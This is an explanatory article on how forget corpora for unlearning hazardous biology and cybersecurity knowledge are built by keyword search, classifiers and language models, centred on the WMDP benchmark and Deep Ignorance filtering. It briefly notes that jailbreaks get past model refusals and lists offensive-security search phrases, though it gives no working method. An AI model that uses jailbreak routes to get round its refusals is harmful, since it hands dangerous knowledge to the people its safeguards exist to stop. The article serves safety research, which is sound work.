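# Building forget corpora for hazardous knowledge by keyword search, by classifier and by language model

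## What is a forget corpus, and why build one by machine?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. In large language models, the targets include private records, copyrighted books, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The developer needs text that represents the knowledge to be removed, called the forget corpus (many papers say "forget set"). Developers can assemble one by keyword search, by running a classifier over a large collection of documents, or by having a language model write it.

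The alternative is to delete the unwanted documents from the training data and train again. Lizzo and Heck (2026) note in their survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, that this removes the data trivially but takes far too much computation at the scale of modern models. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, takes little computation but often destroys unrelated abilities. Unlearning methods aim to be as selective as retraining while using about as much computation as fine-tuning.

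Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model, and users keep finding ways to get past the refusals (jailbreaks). If the knowledge has really been removed, a jailbreak can't extract it.

### The two-part objective

Most unlearning methods adjust the model to make a sum of two losses as small as possible. A loss is a number that the training procedure computes from the model's behavior on a passage and then tries to lower. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general form, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still treats it as typical, with a weight λ on the second term:

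$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. D_f is the forget corpus, and D_r is the retain corpus, the text used to preserve the model's other abilities. A single passage is x, and 𝔼 means the average over passages from the corpus named beneath it. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at handling a forget passage. The retain loss falls as the model's behavior on a retain passage gets closer to what is desired. A larger λ better protects general ability but raises the risk that hazardous knowledge stays in the model.

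The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped, so that each training step makes the forget passages less probable. This is called gradient ascent, and Lizzo and Heck describe it as notoriously unstable at scale. Work on hazardous knowledge repeatedly uses three methods with more stable forget losses.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is

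$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\rVert^2$$

where M_θ(t) is the vector of activations for token t at one chosen layer, M_0(t) is the same vector in the original model, and |x| is the number of tokens in the passage. The vector **u** is a random direction fixed at the start, c sets how far to push along it, and α plays the part of λ. Training drives activations on forget text away from their usual values, to a size that later layers have trouble processing, and holds activations on retain text where they were.

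Representation rerouting (RR) also acts on activations, but without a random target. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) defined the forget loss as the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on a forget passage, with negative values set to zero. The loss therefore stops pushing the two vectors apart once they are at right angles. They designed RR to interrupt harmful answers partway through, but Zhu and colleagues use it to remove knowledge.

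Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) acts on the model's output. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) compare the probabilities the original model gives each next token of a forget passage under two prefaces, one attributing the text to an expert in the field and one to a novice. They train the new model towards the original probabilities multiplied by (P(token | novice) / P(token | expert))^η, where η sets the strength, so that words typical of an expert become less likely. A retain loss preserves the original probabilities on other text, and an optional third loss keeps smaller models fluent.

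### WMDP and its three levels of hazard

Researchers need a measure of hazardous knowledge to find out whether any of this works, but a public exam on real weapons would itself be a hazard. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing gives an expected score of 25%. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

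The question writers, who were academics and technical consultants, started from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack. The biology model runs from the idea for an attack through a cycle of design, building and testing to release. The cybersecurity model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding weaknesses and making tools to exploit them, attacking, and keeping control afterwards. Its writers concentrated on the second stage, which is often the hardest. The chemistry model runs from procurement to deployment. For each stage, the writers asked what an attacker would need to know, then left out the most dangerous answers.

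How far they stepped back depends on a scheme of three hazard levels.

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | What mitochondria do | What ransomware is | Keep |
| Proxy knowledge | Expert-level virology | Reverse engineering | Test and remove |
| True hazards | Recipes for a weapon | Means of attacking a power grid | Never write down |

Proxy knowledge is knowledge close to a hazard but judged safe to publish. In WMDP, it consists of precursors, neighbors or components of the hazardous knowledge. The method works only if a model that loses the proxy knowledge also loses the hazardous knowledge, even though nobody has put the latter into a dataset.

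While writing the biology questions, Li and colleagues set aside 122 as too sensitive to release, and they used these to check whether results on the public questions carry over to more dangerous ones. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track somewhat more dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous knowledge, since the withheld questions came from the same writing process and still test knowledge one question at a time. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine the facts into a working plan. They place more trust in low scores, as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge.

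Older descriptions of WMDP give a different question count and unlearning method. When the Center for AI Safety announced *The WMDP Benchmark*, the set had 4,157 questions and came with a method called CUT. The current figure is 3,668 questions and the current method is RMU, as given in both the revised paper and the conference version. CUT pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction worked just as well, because the gain came from making the activations large.

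### Why the corpus matters so much

That finding has an awkward consequence. If a random direction works, then nothing in RMU's formula has anything to do with biology or computers. The same goes for RR, which only asks that new activations differ from old ones. The forget corpus is the only definition of the hazard that enters the algorithm. (ELM is a partial exception, because its prefaces name the field, but the passages still determine where the comparison between expert and novice takes place.)

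Li and colleagues released forget corpora for biology and cybersecurity, drawn mostly from research papers and from code repositories. They left out chemistry because they doubted that removing it was worth the loss of general ability. RMU with these two corpora cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score in chemistry, which the corpora didn't cover, stayed at 45.8%.

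The same experiment also shows errors in the other direction. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, Zephyr-7B's overall score fell only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. The WMDP paper aimed to preserve knowledge of these introductory topics. College biology, which is less closely related to the hazardous knowledge, dropped from 68.1% to 63.2%.

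In principle, the retain corpus could include ordinary virology to protect that knowledge from being unlearned. Li and colleagues collected such retain corpora but did not use them, because RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. Similar text risks teaching the model again what it has just lost. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and blame that choice for some of the damage to neighboring subjects. Zhu and colleagues also use WikiText. With a retain corpus this general, the separation of hazardous from harmless virology depends almost entirely on the forget corpus.

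The most direct evidence that the choice of forget corpus matters comes from changing only the corpus. Zhu and colleagues ran RMU on the open model Mistral-7B with two cybersecurity forget corpora, the official one from WMDP and another that earlier researchers had scraped from the web and filtered by simple rules. Both lowered the cybersecurity score from 41.5% to around chance, so they would look equally good on that score alone. But accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 50.2% to 48.2% with the official corpus and to 4.5% with the scraped one.

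Another difficulty is that nobody can list everything that counts as hazardous knowledge. When a person asks a company to delete their records, those records can serve as the forget corpus. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such requests from requests to remove a whole domain, such as biosecurity. It also separates the *real* forget set, the relevant passages in the training data, from an *ideal* one that adds every other passage carrying the same information, including paraphrases. For a domain, developers rarely have even the real set, since the full training data is usually unavailable to them, so any corpus they build is only a sample of the domain.

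### Why build one by machine

The simplest reason to build a forget corpus by machine is to save money. The $200,000 spent on WMDP paid for its questions rather than its forget corpora, but the biology corpus still depended on that work. It consists of papers that the experts had used to write questions, so it reflects their judgment about what was relevant. A developer without a benchmark would have to pay for that judgment separately.

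There are also few people who can make this judgment. At least two experts from different organizations checked every WMDP question, and two more specialists assessed whether each biology and chemistry question gave away sensitive information. Even fewer people can read thousands of documents to that standard.

Building a forget corpus by hand is also difficult in a new domain, where it is unclear which sources to search or what to look for. Zhu and colleagues describe the official corpora as the result of a series of human decisions about how to define the threat model, which subfields to cover, which databases to use and how to filter them. Xu and colleagues similarly criticize WMDP's manual collection as inflexible and hard to scale. A developer who learns of a new kind of misuse would want a forget corpus within months.

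The last reason to automate is that a hand-built forget corpus can be dangerous. Li and colleagues chose proxies because a dataset of sensitive material would help attackers, and a hand-built corpus that targeted the top hazard level would be such a dataset. Automation does not clearly solve this. A machine-written corpus of real hazards would be as dangerous to store as a collected one, and a corpus that is safe to store may be safe because it lacks the hazardous material.

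Forget corpora are built in three ways. Keyword search collects existing documents that contain chosen terms. A classifier, or a language model used as a rater, scores existing documents and keeps those above a threshold. A language model used as a generator writes new text, in some versions from only the name of the domain.

Lizzo and Heck caution that the success of methods using synthetic text depends on the quality of that text, and that these methods may not scale to complex domains. Zou and colleagues similarly say that the success of their own method depends largely on how precisely the data evoke the internal states it targets. But "quality" covers at least two separate properties.

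### Precision, coverage and surface vocabulary

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to bake sourdough bread. A search for words such as "starter", "crumb" and "crust" returns 200 passages. Of these, 120 would help someone bake a loaf, 50 are restaurant reviews and histories of famous bakeries, and 30 are about car engines and the Earth's crust.

*Precision* is the share of the selected text that belongs to the target, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. When precision is low, the model loses knowledge it should have kept, because the algorithm treats engines and geology as part of sourdough and degrades them too.

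*Coverage*, also called recall, is the share of the target knowledge that the selected text represents. If baking sourdough takes ten distinct skills and the 120 useful passages deal with only four of them, coverage is 40%, and the model may still give sound advice about the other six. High precision does not ensure high coverage. One excellent recipe copied 200 times has a precision of 100% but could still leave out half of what a baker needs to know. Coverage is also much harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of all ten skills, and writing such a list for a hazardous field comes close to writing down the hazardous knowledge itself.

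The 50 reviews and histories are easy to misjudge because they have the *surface vocabulary* of the field, its typical words and topics, but nobody could use them to bake a loaf. A rater who went by the words would count them as relevant and report a precision of 85% instead of 60%.

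## What does keyword search collect, and what does it miss?

Keyword search is the easiest of the three methods to inspect, because the whole list of terms fits on half a page. Both official WMDP corpora depend on it to some degree. Researchers have since used these corpora for unlearning, for training classifiers and as the standard that a machine-written corpus should match, so their quirks also affect work well beyond the original paper.

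### The biology papers

Li and colleagues took their biology texts from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training data, reports 24,453 papers in the forget corpus and 66,360 in the retain corpus. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) split the forget corpus into 598,933 pieces of roughly 190 words, which is about 4,600 words per paper. That is the length of a full article, although *CRISP* (2025), which introduces another unlearning method, describes the biology texts as abstracts.

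Li and colleagues don't make it fully clear how they collected the forget papers. Their main text describes these as the papers used to write the biology questions, but their appendix describes a collection that *includes* those papers. The benchmark's first version had 1,520 biology questions, so there are about sixteen forget papers per question. Either the question writers read many papers for each question, or many of the papers were collected another way, such as by a PubMed search on the same topics. Outsiders can't tell which is true because, as *Deep Ignorance* notes, Li and colleagues never published which question came from which paper.

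Building the forget corpus from the papers behind WMDP's questions also makes WMDP a weaker test of unlearning. Li and colleagues assumed no access to the questions during unlearning because they wanted methods that generalize from limited samples to a whole field. But a developer who uses their corpus trains the model to mishandle those same papers, so a lower biology score is weaker evidence that the model has also unlearned hazardous biology the question writers didn't look up.

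In April 2024, WMDP's makers removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", meaning that the knowledge was of too little use for harm, according to a copy of the repository's README on Ecosyste.ms. The README lists no matching change to the forget corpus, so the corpus may still contain papers behind the discarded questions.

For the retain corpus, Li and colleagues sampled papers from across general biology and left out any already in the forget corpus. They then used keywords, which they did not publish, to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses), enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, and ways of widening access to pathogens.

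### The cybersecurity passages

The method used to collect the cybersecurity corpus is better documented. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for about twenty phrases, including "binary exploitation", "firewall bypass", "network sniffing" and "red team". Three are variants of "fuzzing", which means feeding a program malformed input until it breaks.

Li and colleagues then gave each passage to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open language model, which wrote out its reasoning and a rating from 0 to 10. Under the instructions, a passage counted as offensive cybersecurity only if it had enough technical detail, and clear enough directions, for a reader to carry out an attack. Text that was merely about hacking, such as a textbook or a list of resources without usable detail, did not count. They kept only passages rated 9 or higher.

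Roughly 1,000 passages remained, according to *WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's download page. *CRISP* counts 986. The passages are unusually long, at around 8,000 tokens each according to *SHRED* (2026), which presents an unlearning method that needs no retain corpus.

In the sourdough example, Mixtral was meant to remove the restaurant reviews and the histories of famous bakeries. This filtering is the only documented step in building either corpus that directly checks whether a text would help someone do harm. But its high threshold also excludes partial explanations that an attacker could combine. Li and colleagues don't report how many passages the search returned, how many Mixtral rejected, or how often a human expert would have agreed with its decisions.

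The closest thing to an audit of either corpus is an appendix to *SHRED*, which quotes from five of the cybersecurity documents. One covers a framework that attackers use to control compromised machines, another lists ways for a program to detect that it is running inside a simulated computer, and a third contains debugger output from an attack on a piece of software. A fourth is a guide to emulating the firmware of home routers, which the appendix classes as benign security research. These examples make it doubtful that everything rated 9 or above is an attack manual, but five documents are too few to estimate precision, especially since the researchers picked them for sharing a word with a test question.

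### What "expert-curated" means

Zhu and colleagues call both official corpora "expert-curated". *Deep Ignorance* uses the same phrase for the biology papers and treats them as "gold" labels for training a classifier. The phrase is partly fair for biology, since experts chose at least some of the papers, but they chose them as sources for exam questions rather than as material a model should forget.

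For cybersecurity the phrase is misleading, because people chose the search terms and wrote the rating instructions, but GitHub's search and Mixtral selected the text. Zhu and colleagues apply the phrase even more loosely, to excerpts from the Harry Potter novels, so in their tables it means little more than "baseline corpus". A generated corpus that performs as well as the official cybersecurity one has matched a keyword search that a language model cleaned up, which is a lower standard than matching a specialist who read every page.

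Tamirisa and colleagues' other "expert-curated" cybersecurity corpus had even less curation. It came from CTFtime, a website about capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text and often publish write-ups of their solutions. They requested every write-up numbered from 1 to 39,181 and kept those longer than 150 characters. Some downloads failed, and they ended up with slightly more than 18,000 write-ups, fewer than half the numbers they had tried but about eighteen times as many texts as the official corpus holds. They used no list of terms and in effect treated any write-up on the site as hazardous.

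That may have been good enough for their purpose of simulating attackers who retrain a model to recover lost knowledge. But when Zhu and colleagues used the scraped corpus for unlearning with RMU, it nearly wiped out Mistral-7B's grade-school arithmetic. A plausible reason is that capture-the-flag contests include cryptography and programming puzzles, so the solutions contain a lot of ordinary mathematics and code.

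Zhu and colleagues take the contrast with the official corpus as evidence that careful human work is crucial. But that work consisted mostly of a list of phrases and a page of instructions, so the result supports automatic filtering at least as well. The ranking also depends on the method. With RR on the same model, the official corpus damaged arithmetic more than the CTFtime corpus did.

### Only published and indexed text can turn up

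A search can't return a document that isn't in the database, and many biomedical articles aren't freely available in full. *MeSHup* (2022), which built a dataset for automatic indexing, downloaded PubMed's records in November 2021 and got 31,850,051 citations. The open collection of full articles in the format it used had 3,601,092, about 11% as many. For most of the rest, a developer could find a title and perhaps an abstract but could not freely collect the article for a forget corpus.

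Some records contain almost no text to search. *Are Abstracts Enough for Hypothesis Generation?* (2018) describes many old entries that contain only a title, and one whose entire text is the word "hypertension". A search for the name of a technique will miss a paper that uses it if the database holds only the paper's title and the title doesn't name the technique. Other records are not in English. Old literature matters here because historical bioweapons make up one of WMDP's six biology categories.

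Hazardous knowledge also appears outside journals. *Deep Ignorance* lists lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions as possible sources, and warns that a classifier trained on the official biology corpus may perform poorly on them because the corpus is almost entirely scientific papers. Unlearning with the same corpus might make a model perform worse on text that reads like a virology journal but barely change its behavior on a plain-language lecture about the same experiment.

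A bias towards public text does less harm in unlearning than it would in a survey of everything known, because the target model also learned mostly from public text. Li and colleagues say that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. Their corpus could therefore represent the papers in a model's training data reasonably well but the rest of that data poorly.

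### Papers leave out the know-how

WMDP's biology questions partly target tacit knowledge, the practical sense a scientist needs when an experiment fails and the protocol doesn't explain why. Journal articles are a poor source for it because scientists usually write up the version that worked and leave out failures such as a contaminated reagent. A forget corpus made of papers will therefore cover findings better than troubleshooting.

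*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) examines a gap between how well texts cover what drugs treat and how well they cover the drugs' harms and limits. The researchers first searched PubMed for each drug's name and took 40 abstracts, sorted by relevance. Because this search might return mostly papers on efficacy and so produce the gap by itself, they replaced it with one that covered treatment and harm equally.

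The share of known drug facts that the texts never named fell by 7.40 percentage points when abstracts from the balanced search were added to Wikipedia, and by 5.81 points with those from the name-only search. Better query wording therefore gained about 1.6 points, a small but useful improvement. These figures are for side effects and don't carry over to weapons knowledge, but in either field a search can't retrieve a fact that nobody wrote down.

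GitHub has roughly the opposite bias. Programmers post working procedures there, and Mixtral was then instructed to reject explanations that lacked procedural detail. As a result, the official biology corpus is heavy on findings and the official cybersecurity corpus is heavy on procedure, so a model trained on both may have different kinds of gaps in each field.

### Ambiguous words and plain words

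Keyword search collects irrelevant documents when a search term has more than one meaning. In *Duplicate Detection with Efficient Language Models for Automatic Bibliographic Heterogeneous Data Integration* (2015), researchers searched for papers on TOR, a protein that helps to control cell growth. Their query excluded the phrase "tor vergata", the name of a university in Rome, but they still had to remove documents on unwanted topics from the results. Another of their search terms, "raptor", can mean a partner of the TOR protein or a bird of prey.

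A developer can fix that kind of ambiguity by excluding a phrase or a topic. Hazardous fields also have a kind that no exclusion phrase can fix, because attackers and defenders use the same word in the same sense. Network administrators "sniff" traffic to find faults, and a "red team" is often hired to attack a client's systems so that the client can repair them. "Dynamic analysis", another of the GitHub search phrases, means studying a program while it runs, which is also how defenders examine malware.

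The biology forget papers also contain ordinary medical material. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract terms from them for a blocklist, and a random sample of those terms included inactivated vaccines, immunosuppressive therapies and an HIV drug. A paper can be a sensible source for a question about dangerous viruses even if most of it is about treating patients, and if the whole paper goes into the forget corpus, the material on treatment is included too.

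Keyword search also misses relevant documents, which is harder to notice than collecting irrelevant ones. For example, a recipe might tell the reader to leave flour and water on a windowsill until the mixture bubbles, then bake it in a hot pot. It would help someone make sourdough, but a search for "starter", "crumb" or "crust" would miss it. In cybersecurity, the equivalent might be a forum post written in slang, or a working script that doesn't include the technique's name.

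*Generating Biomedical Question Answering Corpora from Q&A forums* (2020) collected forum questions whose answers cited PubMed papers, then tested whether search engines would return the same papers when given the questions. PubMed's own search scored lower than others tested, even though it is tuned to what its users type. A mismatch between the everyday wording of the questions and the technical wording of the papers could explain part of this. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people rarely post a question on a forum if a PubMed search would have answered it. Their test can't separate the two explanations.

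A developer who refines a list of search terms by reading the results can easily spot and remove irrelevant documents, but can't see the relevant documents that the search missed. The developer will therefore tend to improve precision and may never learn that coverage is poor.

### The list decides what counts as a threat

Every term list reflects assumptions about what attackers do. At least four of the GitHub phrases concern attacks on physical hardware, such as disturbing a chip's voltage to make it malfunction. None refers to phishing, ransomware or password theft, which are far more familiar to most victims. Searches for "red team" or "cyber operations" may well return documents on these subjects, but only by chance. Security experts with a different idea of the likely attacker would have written a different list and made a model forget different things.

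In biology, Li and colleagues focused on agents that spread from person to person, with less material on lethal agents that don't. They acknowledge that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology. A complete list would itself be a hazard, so any list that is safe to publish deliberately leaves some areas out.

The amount of text on each topic matters, as well as the choice of topics. In the benchmark's first version, viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) accounted for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions, against 240 for dual-use virology. A corpus built from the questions is likely to partly inherit these proportions, which reflect what experts could write questions about safely and well and may not match where the danger lies. Li and colleagues also concede that a static benchmark can't keep up with changing threats. A static corpus has the same problem,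 because a keyword list from 2024 won't include the name of a technique first named in 2026.

### Defensive knowledge that nothing protects

The retain corpus has its own term list, and errors in it are easy to overlook because they concern text that nobody is trying to remove. For example, Li and colleagues say that gene therapy research using viral vectors has significant medical benefits, but viral vectors are among the topics they excluded from the biology retain corpus. A keyword filter would therefore probably drop a paper on using a viral vector to treat an inherited disease. It could also drop a vaccine trial that mentions an excluded virus. Even if these papers never enter the forget corpus, they lose whatever protection the retain corpus would have given them.

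For the cybersecurity retain corpus, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for six topics, none of them about defense: data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming. A developer who uses the official forget and retain corpora would train a model to forget text on attacks and keep text on subjects such as databases, with little text chosen deliberately to cover repairing vulnerabilities or investigating break-ins. Defensive text has far more in common with the attack text than with the database text, so the forget loss is likely to damage the model's knowledge of defense too.

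It is hard to say how much damage this has done. The keyword exclusion can't have caused RMU's large losses in introductory virology and computer security, because those runs used WikiText as the retain text. Li and colleagues released their unused retain corpora in the hope that later methods could use them to unlearn more precisely.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes the original forget and retain texts as difficult to work with, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. The researchers used Google's Gemini Flash to turn passages from both into questions and answers. For retain text, they settled on an even mix of the new question-and-answer pairs and WikiText. This rewriting changes the form of the text, but it can't restore the vaccine and gene-therapy papers that a keyword had already excluded.

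## How do classifiers and model raters choose text, and where do they err?

A keyword filter selects documents only by the strings of letters they contain. A classifier learns from labeled examples and scores each new document by how closely it resembles the hazardous ones. A model rater is a general-purpose language model that rates documents by following written instructions, as Mixtral did for the official cybersecurity corpus. Classifiers and model raters can both, in principle, separate a laboratory protocol from a news story that mentions the same virus. Their accuracy depends on the labels or instructions people supply and on how rare the hazardous text is.

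The best-documented example is *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered hazardous biology out of pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. This filtering didn't produce a forget corpus, but it involved the same problem of finding the hazardous documents among hundreds of millions of others.

Mistakes have different consequences for a filter and a forget corpus, though. If a filter wrongly removes a harmless page, the model loses one page out of hundreds of millions. If the same page enters a forget corpus, training pushes the model to mishandle it and everything like it. Missing a hazardous page matters more for a filter, because the model learns from every hazardous page that gets through. A forget corpus is only a sample, so it can omit most hazardous pages as long as the ones it includes cover the same knowledge. A filter should therefore lean towards catching too much, and a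 forget corpus towards precision. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtering leans towards catching too much.

### A blocklist of 6,178 terms

A language model wrote the keyword blocklist used in the first stage of the filter. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 15,231 papers from the official biology forget corpus and had it extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The model then judged each term separately and kept those relevant to biological risk. Finally, the researchers compared how often each term occurred in the forget papers and in general biology papers, and dropped any term with less than 40% of its occurrences in the forget papers.

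With a cutoff of 40%, a term can stay on the list even if most of its uses are in ordinary biology. But forget papers made up only about a fifth of the biology papers in the training set, so a term at the cutoff still appeared in them about twice as often as it would if its uses were spread evenly.

A random sample of 100 terms includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories widely use to copy DNA. Since a single match is weak evidence, *Deep Ignorance* flagged a document only if it contained at least two terms. This rule flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents and passed the rest with no further check. The stage used negligible compute because it only matched strings.

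### Training the classifier

The flagged documents then went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had trained to score documents from 0 to 1 for hazardous biology. They trained it on 198,184 documents, 67,517 labeled "hazardous" and 130,667 labeled "harmless". The harmless ones were mostly general biology papers and web pages, with some text on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law.

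*Deep Ignorance* used a Llama model to rewrite each forget paper, and a sample of the general ones, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, so that the classifier would also work on text that doesn't read like a scientific paper. These rewrites supplied about two thirds of the hazardous examples. Every version of a paper went on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier couldn't do well on the test by recognizing a paper it had already seen.

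The instructions for lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology, so the rewriting varied the format much more than the vocabulary. The classifier still had few examples of text that covers a topic without its usual terms, such as a sourdough recipe that never uses the word "starter".

The second step added the texts on cybersecurity, economics and other subjects as harmless examples, and the third added real web pages. Llama 3.3 70B labeled about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had flagged, and classified about 8,500 (11%) as hazardous. If those pages are typical, about 89% of the web pages that the blocklist flags are harmless, even though the researchers told the model to label borderline pages as hazardous. The same figures imply that about 1% of all the web pages were hazardous by this broad standard, not counting any that the blocklist missed.

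### Why rare targets make precision low

On the researchers' own evaluation data, the blocklist did much better than 11%. It had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. (Recall here is the share of hazardous *documents* that a filter catches, so it is coverage counted in documents instead of knowledge.) The gap comes largely from the base rate, the share of documents that are hazardous to begin with. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, then

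$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a developer runs a classifier over a million documents, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are hazardous. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 4,750 of the hazardous documents, but it also flags 5% of the 995,000 harmless ones, which is 49,750. Only about 9% of the 54,500 flagged documents are hazardous.

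About 36% of the documents in *Deep Ignorance*'s evaluation data were hazardous. On data with that mix, the same imaginary classifier would have a precision of 91%. Only the base rate has changed, so a precision figure means little without it. To reach even 50% precision on the million documents, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 0.5%.

Using a blocklist first helps because a classifier is more precise when more of the pages it receives are hazardous. The blocklist raised the share of hazardous pages from about 1% to about 11%, and at 11% the hypothetical classifier would reach a precision of around 71%. A real classifier would probably do worse, since the harmless pages that a biology blocklist flags are the ones that look most like hazardous biology.

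But the second stage can't recover anything the blocklist missed, so the whole filter's recall can't exceed the blocklist's. The 98% figure is weak evidence of the blocklist's recall, because the hazardous documents in the evaluation data were papers from the corpus that supplied its terms, rewrites of those papers, and web pages the blocklist had already flagged. The evaluation therefore didn't test whether the filter catches a hazardous forum post written in plain words.

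### Choosing a threshold

Selecting text with a classifier requires choosing a cutoff for its scores. *Deep Ignorance* split long documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105, so long documents had more chances to be removed. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would mean removing even documents with a 98% chance of being harmless. The researchers chose this cutoff because it removed about 5% of the text for the final stage of training, a mix of 89 million documents with extra scientific papers and instructional material. They also trained a model with the more usual cutoff of 0.5.

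| Filter | Share of final-stage documents removed | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

In the main stage of training, which used only web pages, the 0.5 threshold removed 0.94% of documents. That is close to the 1% implied by Llama's labels, so at 0.5 the classifier probably selected about as much as its labelers would have. At 0.0105 it selected far more, including an additional 2.6 million documents in the final stage alone.

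That may be an acceptable trade-off for a filter. A developer who wanted a forget corpus from the same classifier should instead take only the highest-scoring documents, because a few thousand are enough and each mistake does more damage. But these documents are also likely to be the most typical ones, in this case virology papers, so a high threshold improves precision partly by reducing coverage.

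### Basketball, oil prices and .NET code

*Deep Ignorance* prints twelve documents that the filter removed at the 0.0105 threshold, two chosen at random from each of six sources. One is the Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament, which the organizers cancelled after a day because of COVID-19. Another is a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave. A third is a programmer's question about protecting Microsoft .NET code from reverse engineering. All three contained at least two blocklist terms, and the classifier then flagged them.

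Most of the others are biomedical but ordinary, such as a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, and an explanation of how to look for proteins linked to prostate cancer. None of the twelve would be of obvious use to someone making a weapon. These twelve documents can't be used to estimate precision, because the researchers took two from every source, while the great majority of removed documents came from scientific papers and web pages.

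The researchers did not measure the filter's precision on the real training data because labeling enough of it would have been too hard, but they say the false positive rate is probably high. They found that discussion of COVID-19 was a common cause of errors on web pages, and that most removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes.

The COVID-19 errors probably come from the instructions Llama was given for labeling the web pages, which told it to lean towards "hazardous" for technical text about COVID. An oil-price story isn't technical, but a classifier trained on those labels could easily learn to treat pandemic vocabulary as a sign of hazard. Confirming this would require retraining the classifier on labels made without that instruction. The classifier also removed some English-French translation exercises, and the researchers suspect that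 these confused it because it had trained only on English. The error on the .NET question remains unexplained.

### A classifier copies the mistakes in its labels

Training teaches a classifier to match its labels, even when they are wrong. In the sourdough example, suppose someone labels the 50 restaurant reviews and bakery histories as baking instructions. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly will collect restaurant reviews from across the web, and it will score very well on test data labeled by the same person. More training data with the same mislabeling would only make it reproduce the mistake more consistently.

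*Deep Ignorance* labeled scientific papers "hazardous" solely because they belonged to the official forget corpus, which contains a good deal of ordinary medicine. The blocklist came from the same papers. Because the blocklist and the classifier share this source, when both flag an article about treating hepatitis, their agreement adds little evidence that the article is dangerous.

A badly chosen label does the most harm when it names a whole field. Zhu and colleagues assembled two baselines, Filter-Bio and Filter-Cyber, to compare their machine-written corpora with corpora selected from existing text. According to their main text, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the relevant samples for both from The Pile and TxT360, two large public text collections.

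Their appendix gives a different account. It attributes Filter-Bio to Tamirisa and colleagues, and describes it as a part of The Pile selected with the keyword "Biology". Filter-Cyber came from research papers and abstracts in TxT360, selected with the keyword "Computer Science". The appendix prints instructions only for Filter-Cyber, in which the model judges whether a paper falls into the named domain and replies true or false. It is therefore unclear whether any language model helped choose the biology texts.

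On either account, the label was far too broad, because computer science includes papers on database design and scheduling algorithms. In the WMDP benchmark's three-level scheme, most of this material is basic knowledge that the model should keep. Academic abstracts also contain few working attack procedures, so the corpus probably has low coverage as well as low precision.

One experiment shows both faults. When Zhu and colleagues used RMU with Filter-Cyber on Llama-3-8B, the model's cybersecurity score only went from 46.8% to 46.7%. The model still lost a great deal of knowledge outside what that test measures, and its score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, fell from 63.8% to 36.8%.

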